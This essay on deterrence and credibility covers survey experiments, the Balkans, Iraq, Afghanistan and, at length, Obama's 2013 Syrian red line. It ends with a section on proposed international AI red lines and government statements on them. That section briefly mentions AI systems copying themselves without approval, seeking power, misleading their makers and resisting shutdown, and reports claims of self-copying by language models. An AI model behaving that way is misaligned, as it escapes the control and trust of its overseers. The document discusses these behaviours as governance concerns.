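These are large effects, but the participants were shown the record and, at least in the abstract version, had little else to go on. They also risked nothing by being wrong. Press argues that leaders think differently when a mistake could lose them a war. Renshon and colleagues expect real decision makers to reason more carefully than the public, but they think this would make leaders more likely to use the record sensibly. The experiments cannot settle that disagreement because no leaders took part.

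Unlike Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and colleagues found that a change of leader weakens the effect of the record, which fell from 51 percentage points to 28 when A's leader had complete control of foreign policy. Even leaders with "very little" control acquired some reputation of their own. The results may differ partly because the experiment told participants who the leader was and how much power he had. The historical data mix dictators with prime ministers, and a rival may not know who made the decision.

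*How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations*, a chapter by the political scientist Danielle Lupton, describes another survey experiment, this one on how people judge a new leader's resolve. Of the background facts she varied, only the state's reputation and its interest in the issue consistently affected those judgments, and both worked in combination with what the leader then said and did. A new president would therefore inherit some of the doubts his predecessor created, but people would also judge him by his own conduct.

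Lupton's result gives both the past record and present interests a role, and so does the experiment in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, 2019). It used a conjoint design, which randomly varies many features of a situation so that researchers can estimate the influence of each. Ordinary Americans relied heavily on countries' capabilities and stakes, as Press argued, but also on their signals in the crisis and their past actions. They and a group of elite decision makers also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, the opposite of what Fearon's theory of audience costs would suggest.

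Experiments with unnamed countries are clean, but they leave out people's feelings about real ones. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2022 survey of 13,051 people in 11 countries around China. Participants imagined a crisis between China and their own country and estimated how likely China was to use force, impose economic punishment or back down. People thought China more resolved if they considered it more powerful or if they disliked it, and dislike predicted their answers about as strongly as beliefs about its power. Because the survey was taken at one time, it cannot show which came first, and people may dislike China because they expect it to attack.

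Feelings may help explain why observers disagreed so much about China's conduct that August. For months, Chinese officials had warned of dire consequences if Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and an editor at a state-run tabloid raised the possibility of shooting down her plane. She landed and left safely. China then held exercises around the island and fired missiles into the sea. According to Chubb and colleagues, many foreign observers concluded that China was ready to fight over Taiwan, while others concluded that it would not carry out its threats. An official warning of "dire consequences" is vague enough to allow both conclusions, unlike an official promise to shoot down the plane.

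Governments also judge each other through committees and cabinets, but most of these experiments questioned people one at a time. Chubb and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wayne and colleagues in which groups tended to see adversaries as more resolved than individuals did. If cabinets do the same, they may be slower than survey participants to dismiss an opponent who has backed down.

### Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq

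Harvey and Mitton studied American confrontations with smaller powers after the Cold War, looking for leaders who had judged the United States by its record. They expect deterrence to fail if any of four conditions is missing: communication, commitment, capability or resolve. A good record is evidence only of resolve, so it cannot replace the other three. The lakeside town would lack capability once its laboratory closed, however many factories it had fined before. The list does not include detection and authority separately, perhaps because a superpower facing a small state usually has less trouble with them.

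The theory is more realistic than the past actions theory that Press tested, but it is also harder to prove wrong. Unless researchers decide in advance how much each condition counts, they can explain any outcome afterwards by calling one condition too weak or another strong enough to make up for it. Harvey and Mitton acknowledge this. Their cases are most useful for the narrower question of whether adversaries took past conduct into account at all.

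They describe more than a dozen confrontations in Bosnia in which the Bosnian Serbs tested the limits that the United States and its allies had set. The violence grew when the allies did nothing and subsided when they mobilized or bombed. On 28 August 1995, a mortar attack killed 37 people at a market in Sarajevo, and two days later NATO began its largest military operation up to that time. NATO wanted the Serbs to stop shelling the UN's "safe areas", open the roads into Sarajevo and withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city. During a pause in the bombing, the Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, accepted every demand except the withdrawal. NATO resumed bombing on 5 September, and nine days later the Serbs agreed to move the weapons.

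Harvey and Mitton think Mladic held out because NATO had stopped earlier bombing campaigns too soon and had failed to protect Srebrenica that July. This is plausible, but they quote nothing from Mladic showing he reasoned this way. During the same weeks, Croatian and Bosnian government troops were taking large areas from the Serbs, so he had another reason to give way.

NATO had also held back earlier partly because UN troops on the ground were vulnerable to retaliation. In May 1995, the Bosnian Serbs responded to air strikes by taking hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage, including soldiers from NATO countries. By the end of August, the UN had moved its most exposed troops out of reach. If Mladic expected NATO to stop again because it had stopped in May, he overlooked that it had stopped partly because of hostages he no longer held.

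Over dinner in late 1998, during the Kosovo crisis, the American envoy Richard Holbrooke reminded the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milosevic, that he faced massive bombing if he rejected an American proposal. Milosevic replied that he was sure "the bombing will be very polite". In March 1999 he told Germany's foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, "I can stand death—lots of it—but you can't." He gave in after NATO bombed for 78 days.

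Neither remark mentions an earlier crisis. Milosevic might have expected polite bombing because NATO's campaign in Bosnia had been short, or because he thought Western governments cared little about Kosovo. In his remark to Fischer, he compared how much each side was willing to lose, much like the comparison of interests that Press describes. The link to past conduct comes mainly from later analysts. Steven Burg, for instance, judged that Milosevic probably took into account the limited bombing of Bosnia and Iraq. Harvey and Mitton accept that Milosevic had other reasons to resist, including Kosovo's symbolic importance and pressure at home.

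Saddam Hussein is the clearest example of an adversary who judged what the United States would do by what it had done before. In 1991 the United States drove his army out of Kuwait but did not go on to Baghdad. In December 1998 it bombed Iraq for four days over his refusal to cooperate with UN disarmament demands, but sent no ground troops. George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him after his capture, said that in 2003 Saddam had expected another attack like the one in 1998. Saddam had "survived that once", Piro said, and was willing to accept the same damage again.

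Here the expectation comes directly from a named past event. The evidence is still second-hand, from a prisoner who had a strong motive to present a disastrous decision as a reasonable one. But it agrees with recordings from 1990 and 1991, which Harvey and Mitton cite as evidence that Saddam already thought Americans could not bear heavy casualties.

Milosevic and Saddam both expected the United States to act but thought they could withstand the punishment (C in the earlier inequality). Holbrooke had threatened massive bombing, so Milosevic did disbelieve part of the threat. Still, their mistakes came from a record of limited punishment, not of inaction. A government that always responds, but mildly, may teach its adversaries that they can withstand its punishments.

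### After the fall of Kabul

Almost all of this research concerns states that could have fought and chose not to, or that fought with only part of their strength. In the experiments that varied a country's record, participants were not told that the country had backed down because it lacked the means. Nobody has run an experiment in which observers learn that a state could not have enforced its red line and then judge its next commitment. The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 comes closer to such a case, because it raised doubts about competence as well as resolve.

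The United States had agreed with the Taliban in February 2020 to leave Afghanistan, but the speed of the government's collapse was a surprise. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, while American troops were still leaving, and pictures of the chaotic evacuation were seen around the world. Gallup happened to be conducting surveys in many countries at the time. In *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, Myrick and Marble (2026) compared the answers of people interviewed in the month before the Taliban entered Kabul with those of people interviewed in the month after, using a sample of 17,258 people in 24 countries.

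Approval of American leadership fell by about 7 percentage points in a simple comparison and by about 3 in a comparison of people within the same country. The preferred estimate, which also allows for existing trends, is a fall of 4.7 points. Approval had risen by 12 points when Joe Biden replaced Donald Trump in January 2021. Approval of Russia and China did not rise as approval of the United States fell.

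Approval is different from credibility, since someone could think Biden had mismanaged the evacuation and still be certain that the United States would defend Japan. The sample included Brazil, India and Nigeria but not Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Germany, so it provides little evidence about the people who rely most on American protection. It also cannot show how long the damage lasted.

Myrick and Marble describe survey experiments in South Korea that asked about American commitments. South Koreans who were thinking about the withdrawal became more confident in American protection when they recognized that it might free resources for East Asia. They seem to have considered what the United States could now do for them, as well as what its departure showed about its character. A retreat from one region can therefore reassure an ally in another that its protector will have the means to defend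 it.

An article in War on the Rocks argued that the real danger to American credibility after Afghanistan was how others saw the country's military power and effectiveness. Observers might use past operations to predict how well American forces would perform next time, and the United States might shift less of its attention to Asia than optimists expected. An ally who believed this could be sure that American forces would come to its aid and still doubt that they would win.

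## The Syrian chemical-weapons red line and its aftermath

In August 2012, President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later, the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas, and Obama did not order a military strike. Americans were still arguing about that decision when Kabul fell eight years later. Some writers treat the episode as proof that empty threats damage credibility, while others think the threat worked.

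### The warning and the small attacks

Obama drew the line on 20 August, in answer to a question at a press briefing he had dropped in on. The reporter Chuck Todd asked whether he might use the military in Syria, if only to keep its chemical weapons safe. Syria was in the second year of a civil war between President Bashar al-Assad and rebels trying to overthrow him. Obama replied that his red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", which would change his calculus. He added that there would be "enormous consequences" if the weapons moved or anyone used them.

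The phrase "a whole bunch" would let the United States overlook a small attack, while the second version covers any use. Neither version commits the United States to bombing or any other specific response. In the same answer, Obama said that Assad had lost legitimacy and needed to step down, so Assad could expect the United States to want him gone even if he obeyed the warning about chemical weapons.

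According to *Is Obama's Red Line a Green Light?*, a Brookings opinion article from spring 2013, the White House told members of Congress in late April that Syria seemed to have used small amounts of the nerve agent sarin, though American intelligence agencies held this view only "with varying degrees of confidence". When reporters pressed Obama about his red line, he answered that the intelligence "doesn't tell us when they were used, how they were used", in an exchange printed by the Washington Examiner. In June the administration said it was confident that Assad's forces had used sarin, and it promised the rebels more help. Harvey and Mitton count 11 chemical attacks before August 2013 to which the United States did not respond.

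The Brookings article suggests that Assad's circle understood this. Its author had spoken to Syrians who knew senior security officers, some since childhood. They said that the regime took American statements as a "green light" to continue its campaign, and that its scientists were looking for ways to use gas in areas of about one square kilometre, where bombing had already driven out most civilians, so that the attacks would attract less foreign attention. The author concluded that the regime thought the red line "had to be tested". This is second-hand evidence from unnamed people, but the article appeared months before the large attack, so hindsight did not shape it.

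On 21 August 2013 sarin killed many hundreds of people in Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs near Damascus. The Century Foundation's *Red Line Redux* calls it the deadliest chemical attack since Saddam Hussein gassed Iraqi Kurds at Halabja in 1988. In remarks on 30 August, recorded in Public Papers of the Presidents, Obama put the toll at well over 1,000, including hundreds of children. Assad denied responsibility but never offered a convincing alternative account.

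### The strike that did not happen

Obama prepared a missile strike with Britain and France. On 29 August the British House of Commons rejected military action by 285 votes to 272. According to a later summary in The National, members were wary after the backlash over the Iraq war, and some saw too little evidence that Assad's forces were responsible for the chemical attack. Two days after the vote, Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. In early September the Senate's foreign relations committee backed a draft resolution allowing a campaign of up to 90 days. The full Congress never voted on it, and Obama would probably have lost.

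On 9 September a reporter in London asked Secretary of State John Kerry whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over "every single bit" of his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad was not about to do it. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea within hours. Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, announced terms in Geneva on 14 September. On 27 September the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2118, which required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. The Council also said it would impose measures if Syria disobeyed, but doing so would require a second vote, which Russia could veto.

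Assad's government then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and gave inspectors a list of its stocks and factories. The last 8 per cent of the declared stockpile left the country in June 2014. Harvey and Mitton call the outcome a clear victory for coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to change an opponent's conduct without a war.

### Chlorine, sarin and two rounds of strikes

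Chlorine attacks began before the last shipment left. Chlorine has many industrial uses, so Syria did not have to declare it or hand it over, although international law forbids using it as a weapon. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, found compelling evidence of chlorine attacks, and witnesses described helicopters, which the rebels did not have. The United States accused Assad of further attacks in 2015 but did little about them, as Singh (2016) complained in *Red Line Revisited*. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have punished Syria for using chemical weapons.

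On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the northern town of Khan Shaykhun. Donald Trump, who had become president in January, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days. A year later, after chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus, the United States, Britain and France struck three sites linked to the chemical programme.

The 2017 sarin attack damaged the claim that the 2013 deal had disarmed Syria, because Assad had promised to give up his sarin. Harvey and Mitton, writing before the attack, knew about the use of chlorine but could describe it as a gap in the treaty. Quillen (2026) writes in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons* that Assad had kept part of his arsenal. Singh had already reported that the regime used its control over the inspectors' movements and security to obstruct them.

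Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and his forces did not use chemical weapons to stop them. The new government let OPCW inspectors back in. In 2025 the organisation estimated that more than a hundred sites might have been involved in the chemical programme, far more than Assad had ever declared. These sites did not necessarily hold weapons, and looters and Israeli bombs had reached some of them before the inspectors did. But the estimate suggests how much the inspectors of 2013 and 2014 depended on what Assad chose to tell them.

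### What the United States lacked

The United States had warships in the eastern Mediterranean and more than enough missiles. It was less sure of almost everything else.

American agencies were confident that they had detected the violation, but they could not convince others. Shannon (2013), in *Broadening the Reputation Debate Over Syria*, blames this on an "Iraq Effect". The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, and ten years later foreign governments and publics doubted its intelligence. Obama wanted to act before UN inspectors had finished their report, which confirmed the use of sarin but did not identify who had used it. Most accounts describe how the red line damaged American credibility, but the red line was also weakened by earlier damage, which had more to do with the country's reputation for accuracy and honesty than with its reputation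 for resolve.

Obama's legal authority to strike was also doubtful. Russia and China would have vetoed any resolution allowing force, and Syria had not attacked the United States, so he could not plausibly claim self-defence. Responsible Statecraft's *10 years after Obama's embarrassing 'red line' retreat* argues that a strike would have been illegal for that reason. Obama said that he had the power to act without Congress but chose to ask for its approval anyway. Trump struck Syria in 2017 without asking Congress or the Security Council, and neither stopped him, so a president willing to ignore these objections could have struck in 2013. According to Responsible Statecraft, Obama concluded that he should never ask Congress again, and a year later he bombed Islamic State militants in Iraq and Syria without a new vote.

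Obama had little support from allies or voters. After the British vote, only France was still ready to take part. Germans staunchly opposed intervention even after Ghouta, and the Carnegie Endowment (2013) praised Chancellor Angela Merkel for never speaking of red lines. In an NBC poll of 30 August, half of Americans were willing to back a limited strike, according to The Washington Institute. A week later, at a summit in St Petersburg, Obama conceded that the public was against him, as Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)* reported.

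The hardest problem was finding a strike that would stop chemical attacks, as Obama wanted, without taking the United States into the war. Kerry promised that any action would be "unbelievably small". Missiles could wreck aircraft and headquarters, but bombing the chemical stores risked releasing the gas. Obama told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg in 2016 that a missile strike could not have eliminated the weapons, and that Assad might have survived it and boasted of defying the United States. Assad was fighting to stay in power, and probably to stay alive, so he might have tolerated a strike small enough for American voters to accept.

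The later strikes offer a rough test of that worry. Responsible Statecraft argues that they accomplished nothing and that strikes in 2013 would have accomplished nothing either. By March 2018, there were signs of repeated chlorine attacks since late 2017 (Tertrais 2018, *Syria*), and the Douma attack followed in April. But Khan Shaykhun seems to have been the last large sarin attack. The 2017 missile strike may have persuaded Assad to return to chlorine, which is cheaper and less deadly, and that would be a real but limited success.

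The United States could have enforced the red line if that meant punishing Assad in some way for crossing it. It is far less certain that it could have stopped him from using chemical weapons without a much larger war. Officials who demanded that Obama keep his word often did not say which they meant.

### Why Assad gave up his weapons

Harvey and Mitton think Assad gave way because past American actions made him believe the threat. He and Vladimir Putin had seen limited air campaigns grow, first over Kosovo and then over Libya, where the bombing of 2011 helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. They could not be sure that an "unbelievably small" strike would stay small. Harvey and Mitton argue that American interests in Syria cannot explain why Assad gave way, because the sceptics themselves insisted that the United States had no important interest there.

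The timing fits this reading poorly. An attack looked most likely in the last days of August, but by 9 September Britain had dropped out and Congress was turning against a strike. Peter Feaver, whom Harvey and Mitton quote, concluded that Putin and Assad "acted at the moment when they least had to fear the strike". Harvey and Mitton reply that if the two men had thought Obama was bluffing, they would have done better to wait, because Assad would have kept his weapons and Congress would have humiliated Obama in public.

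Both sides can be partly right, because a threat can work even if it is unlikely to be carried out. Suppose the weapons were worth 10 to Assad and an American air campaign would have done him 60 in damage. He should give them up if he thinks the chance of an attack is above one in six. If he can secretly keep a third of them, he loses less than 7 by surrendering the rest, and a chance of about one in nine is enough. Harvey and Mitton assumed that the deal was a painful defeat for Assad. After Khan Shaykhun, his loss looks smaller, so a less credible threat would have been enough to produce the deal.

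The deal also benefited Assad. A Washington Institute commentary argued that it made him an "indispensable partner", because only he could deliver the weapons, and that Washington would make no serious effort to remove him until they were gone. Singh thought the deal may have been a lifeline. A ruler might accept such terms even if he only slightly feared his opponent.

Harvey and Mitton also use the American record to explain opposite results. They say Assad ignored the first warning partly because the United States had a reputation for avoiding casualties, then obeyed the second because it had a reputation for bombing. They attribute the change to a "tipping point", the scale of the killing at Ghouta, after which Obama made his threats explicit and sent ships. This is plausible, since the United States had also acted after massacres in Bosnia and Kosovo. But they admit that documents on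 Russia's influence over Damascus are scarce, and they quote nothing from Assad or Putin that mentions Kosovo or Libya.

*The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (Bowen, Knopf and Moran, 2020) treats the warning and the disarmament demand as separate attempts at coercion. Deterrence failed repeatedly, culminating in the Ghouta attack, but compellence, the demand that Assad hand over his weapons, partly succeeded. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to give in publicly. Knopf called this reversal of the usual pattern "a nice little academic mystery" in an interview with Middlebury, his university.

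One explanation for why Assad defied the American threat before Ghouta but agreed to give up his chemical weapons afterwards rests on three influences on the target: whether he believes the threat, how badly he wants to do what is forbidden, and whether he expects to be safe if he obeys. Before Ghouta, Assad feared the rebels near his capital more than he feared American aircraft. He also had no reason to think restraint would protect him, since Obama had called for his removal. Gaddafi had given up his own weapons programmes in 2003, and NATO had helped to bring him down eight years later. In September 2013 Russia could credibly assure Assad that he would remain in power without the weapons, which the United States could not do.

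This account fits the order of events better than one based on credibility alone. If Assad had simply become convinced that Obama would strike, the offer should have come in August. Instead, it came when the Russians found terms that let him survive. The account also explains why Bowen and colleagues criticize the "resolve plus bombs" formula, the habit of answering every failure of deterrence by sounding tougher and threatening air strikes, since looking tougher does not help much if the target thinks he will lose everything by complying.

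Quillen, who worked on weapons of mass destruction in American intelligence, admires the 2025 book in which the three scholars extended their argument, but he finds the argument too flexible. When a threat fails, they can say that the target did not believe it, wanted the forbidden thing too much, or lacked assurance. Part of their evidence that Assad felt desperate is that he used sarin, yet he used none in late 2024, when he was about to lose everything. The scholars answer that his army was too weak and the collapse too quick, which may be true. Quillen still thinks the 2024 case is a problem for a theory in which Assad used gas mainly to survive.

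### Whether the retreat encouraged Assad

Critics of Obama often say that his retreat taught Assad he could gas people safely. The best evidence would be records of what Assad's officers said when they planned later attacks. Without those records, the available evidence is the pattern of attacks, which is mixed.

Before Ghouta, the pattern supports the critics fairly well. The attacks grew while nobody punished them, and the Brookings article reported at the time that the regime was testing the line. After September 2013, the evidence is more mixed. Assad switched to chlorine and avoided large sarin attacks for more than three years. He had less sarin than before but clearly still had some, so the long gap makes it less likely that Obama's failure to strike had convinced him sarin was safe to use.

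The change came soon after Trump took office. Trump had said that he cared more about fighting the Islamic State than about Assad, and at the end of March 2017 American officials said that removing Assad was no longer a priority. According to Quillen, the scholars think Assad believed the threat of force had weakened when Obama left. If so, Assad still took Obama's threat seriously, at least about sarin, years after Obama had supposedly destroyed its credibility.

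The chlorine attacks are stronger evidence for the critics. Obama's words in 2012 covered all chemical weapons, yet years of chlorine attacks brought no American strike. Quillen writes that this left Assad wondering where the line was. Obama had warned that doing nothing would signal that the international rule against chemical weapons "doesn't mean much". Singh thinks the deal weakened that rule, and adds that the Islamic State also used chemical weapons. But the Islamic State was already at war with the United States and had little reason to study what happened to Assad.

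### Russia, Crimea and the other adversaries

Press, Mercer and the Harvard professor Stephen Walt said that a retreat in Syria would not make adversaries bolder elsewhere. Press and Mercer wrote in May 2013, before Ghouta and before Obama threatened a specific strike, so they were defending inaction over smaller attacks and a vaguer warning. In the passage The American Conservative quotes, Press and Lind predicted that North Korea's leader would consider Washington's six-decade alliance with Seoul, and that Iran's leaders would consider America's clear interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

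North Korea did not invade the South, and Iran signed an interim agreement limiting its nuclear programme in November 2013, two months after the Syrian deal. Both facts fit the sceptics' view, but they are weak evidence for it, because few of the sceptics' opponents had expected an invasion and sanctions gave Iran separate reasons to negotiate.

After Ghouta, Walt's *Why are we going to war in Syria?* called the appeal to credibility "especially silly". Walt argued that nobody could doubt Obama would use force, because he had sent more troops to Afghanistan, bombed Libya and ordered many drone strikes. This is a good answer to the critics, but it relies on Obama's past conduct. Someone who accepts current calculus theory, which holds that credibility depends only on present power and interests, should not need that evidence.

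The most serious charge is that Obama's failure to enforce the red line encouraged Russia to move against Ukraine. Russian troops seized Crimea in late February 2014, five months after Resolution 2118, and Moscow annexed it in March. The writer Mark Moyar said that the failure "led Russia, China and other adversaries to seek new gains", a claim The American Conservative quotes and rejects. Documents or testimony showing that Putin or his advisers cited Syria when they estimated how the Americans would react could support the charge.

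The fall of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, explains the timing of Russia's move on Crimea better than Syria does, although the order of events fits Moyar's argument. Yanukovych, whom Russia supported, fled Kyiv on 21 February after months of protests. Putin said in a 2015 Russian documentary that, at the end of an all-night meeting about rescuing Yanukovych, he ordered work to begin on taking Crimea. His account is self-serving, and even if it is true, Syria may also have made him more confident. But Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, four years before Obama first spoke of a red line.

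The United States had never promised to fight for Ukraine, so Putin could have taken Crimea without expecting to meet American troops even if he had thought that Americans kept every military commitment. Syria might have led him to expect weaker sanctions or less help for Kyiv, but that is a smaller claim than Moyar's and harder to test.

The historian Hal Brands makes a more careful version of the argument in a passage that The American Conservative quotes. He concedes that it is difficult to say how the perceived weakness affected anyone's calculations, but adds that it "surely did not have a stabilizing effect". The worry is reasonable, but almost no later event could disprove it.

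Jennifer Lind argued the opposite after Crimea, in an essay that Dartmouth published. She doubted that anyone in Beijing would say, "Obama won't defend Japan because he didn't bomb Syria". She expected the Chinese to think about the American fleet and America's interest in Japan. Her example suits her argument because that interest is much larger and better known than America's interest in Syria. America's interest in Crimea fell somewhere between the two, which is one reason people still argue about that case.

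Russia's intervention in Syria gives the critics a better case. Russian aircraft began bombing Assad's enemies in September 2015, and Singh thinks Obama's retreat may have been a factor. Both decisions concerned the same war. Duck of Minerva suggested that Russia might rightly have inferred from the lack of a strike that American interests in Syria were limited, without concluding anything about American interests elsewhere. Assad was also losing ground in 2015, so Putin had an urgent reason to act whatever he thought of Obama.

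### What allies and Americans said

France had the clearest grievance because its forces were ready to strike when Obama called President François Hollande on 31 August to say he would seek congressional approval first. Hollande had prepared the French public for a joint operation, but had to cancel French participation because France would not act alone. In *The Thick Red Line*, Lewis and Tertrais (2017) conclude that whether or not the American policy was wise, its execution was "bungled" and did unnecessary harm to relations with France.

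France kept working with the United States and bombed Syria alongside American forces in 2018. It had mainly complained that Washington changed a shared plan at the last moment. That gave France reason to doubt Washington's word about the next joint operation, but much less reason to doubt that Americans would defend France.

Saudi Arabia and Israel also complained. Ian Bremmer, a political analyst quoted by The American Conservative, wrote that Israelis questioned how far Washington would go to protect them and that Saudis began to doubt its commitment to containing Iran. In October 2013 Saudi Arabia turned down a Security Council seat it had worked to win, citing the Council's failure in Syria among its reasons. Governments rarely give up something they wanted in order to protest, so the refusal is stronger evidence of discontent than a remark to a journalist.

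The Saudis wanted Assad to lose, and they were already angry that Obama had not protected Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, from the 2011 uprising. An ally that wants a war has a motive to say that American credibility depends on fighting it. Shannon predicted in September 2013 that the Saudis, the Israelis and the Syrian rebels might be disheartened but that Japan, South Korea and NATO would not be. This prediction fits Mercer's view that allies blame an unwelcome retreat on the character of the country that retreated, and Downs and Jones's view that doubt should be limited to commitments similar to the one that failed.

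Singh says allies in Europe and Asia also brought up Syria as they weighed American promises. Responsible Statecraft's claim that no ally lost faith is too strong, given the French and Saudi reactions. But an ally that mentions Syria while asking for more troops or weapons is also bargaining, so its words do not show that it has come to expect abandonment. Better evidence would be a change in behavior that its officials privately attributed to Syria, such as building its own nuclear weapons or making terms with a rival.

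The polls that commentators cited in September 2013 mostly asked whether people wanted a strike. Polls that asked people in allied countries, before and after that month, whether the United States would defend them would help show whether its credibility suffered. Shibley Telhami, who studies Arab public opinion, argued in Brookings' *Questioning U.S. Credibility with Syria* that the United States remained "a feared superpower" in the Middle East, and that Arabs had doubts about America but not about its readiness to use force.

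American politicians treated the retreat as a disgrace. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Leon Panetta, Obama's former defence secretary, said that once a president draws a red line, the country's credibility depends on him backing it up. In *Trump’s red lines mean nothing now*, Zakaria recalls that Trump called the episode "a disaster" and that Marco Rubio, then a senator, spoke of "generational and reputational damage".

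Trump had publicly urged Obama not to attack Syria, and Rubio had voted against the resolution in the Senate committee. Their later criticism of Obama for not striking is close to what the experiments on audience costs would predict, since people who do not want a war may still punish a leader for threatening one and backing down. It may also be ordinary party politics. Obama could not run for president again, so voters never had a direct chance to punish him. He told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that he was "very proud" of the decision not to strike.

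### The limits of a single case

Measuring how much the retreat damaged American credibility requires knowing what would have happened if Obama had struck. The strike he was planning might have resembled the one in 2017, which damaged an air base but left Assad defiant and was followed by another gas attack within a year. Obama's critics tend to imagine a strike that kept America's word and frightened Assad into obedience. A weak strike could have taught Assad and others that they could survive American punishment, as Saddam Hussein learned from the bombing of 1998, so enforcing the red line might also have damaged American credibility.

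Observers could also hold several different decisions against Obama. He announced the line apparently without consulting his advisers, did not punish smaller attacks, said publicly that he would strike, went to Congress when France was ready to act, and accepted a deal that left Assad with some of his weapons. A French official and a Saudi prince might both say that they trusted America less after 2013 but be objecting to different decisions. If Obama had asked Congress before he asked Hollande to prepare his aircraft, he could have reached the same deal and angered France less.

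Some of the argument does not need a counterfactual. The Syrian case shows that the target of a threat may make a concession without thinking an attack likely. It also gives fairly good evidence that ignoring small violations invited larger ones in the same war. The evidence for any effect on Crimea is much weaker, and there is hardly any for an effect on Korea or Japan.

Historians may learn more now that Assad has lost power. Much of what they know about how Saddam judged the United States comes from recordings and files that American forces captured in Iraq. If similar records survive in Damascus, they could show whether Assad's officers discussed the unanswered attacks before Ghouta, and how likely they thought a strike was as of 9 September 2013. They would be less useful for explaining why Putin took Crimea, because records of that decision would be in Moscow.

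## International red lines for AI

Obama drew the Syrian red line himself and had warships within range to enforce it. Most red lines for AI, by contrast, come from scientists and campaigners, who can only ask governments to enforce them. Governments have committed to much less, and they have rarely said who would check for violations or what would happen to violators.

### What scientists and campaigners want to forbid

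In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings about the dangers of advanced AI. They agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do any of these things.

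Some of these limits would be easier to police than others. Copying is an identifiable event, so an inspector would know what to look for, but people could argue for years about when a gain in power is undue. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of red lines on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that negotiators agree on examples of clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. One definition it offers would forbid actions that leave a system substantially more able to achieve goals in future, which would also rule out renting a faster computer on a user's instructions.

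The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and a policy group called The Future Society launched in September 2025, is broader and less specific. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and senior staff at AI companies. They urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers give examples, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that nobody can switch off, but they endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

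The Global Call hasn't said where its red lines are. This made it easier to sign, because a former president and a company's chief scientist can both want limits without agreeing on where to put them, but it also means that nobody can cross them. The organisers acknowledge that "there is no single global authority for AI". For enforcement, they propose a treaty and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, neither of which exists, and national regulators who would license advanced systems and punish violations.

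Researchers have published claims that language models have already copied themselves without human approval. More research and appeals have followed, but no penalty.

### What governments have agreed to

The campaign had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, more than 80 countries signed the summit's declaration, including China, Russia and the United States. The United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. The New Delhi declaration is not binding, stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and commits its signatories to little.

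In July, all 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) lists red lines among the priorities for countries to discuss. The meeting had no power to bind its members. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

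The campaign had also hoped that the UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief on which red lines inspectors could verify. The panel presented its first report in Geneva, but its chairs declined to recommend any policies because they thought this would politicise their evidence. Its next briefs will cover the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work. The brief on governance instruments might help, though it is not specifically about verifying red lines.

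The leaders of Norway and Finland went further on 21 September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission declared that AI must remain under human control. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The consequence of crossing a threshold would therefore be a meeting of states. Neither the United States nor China is listed as a signatory.

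In November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments, researchers and companies together to support the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which they agreed to build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, and promised shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the text had no means of enforcement.

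The United States and China have made narrower statements to each other. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. On 20 November 2026, after President Trump had met President Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

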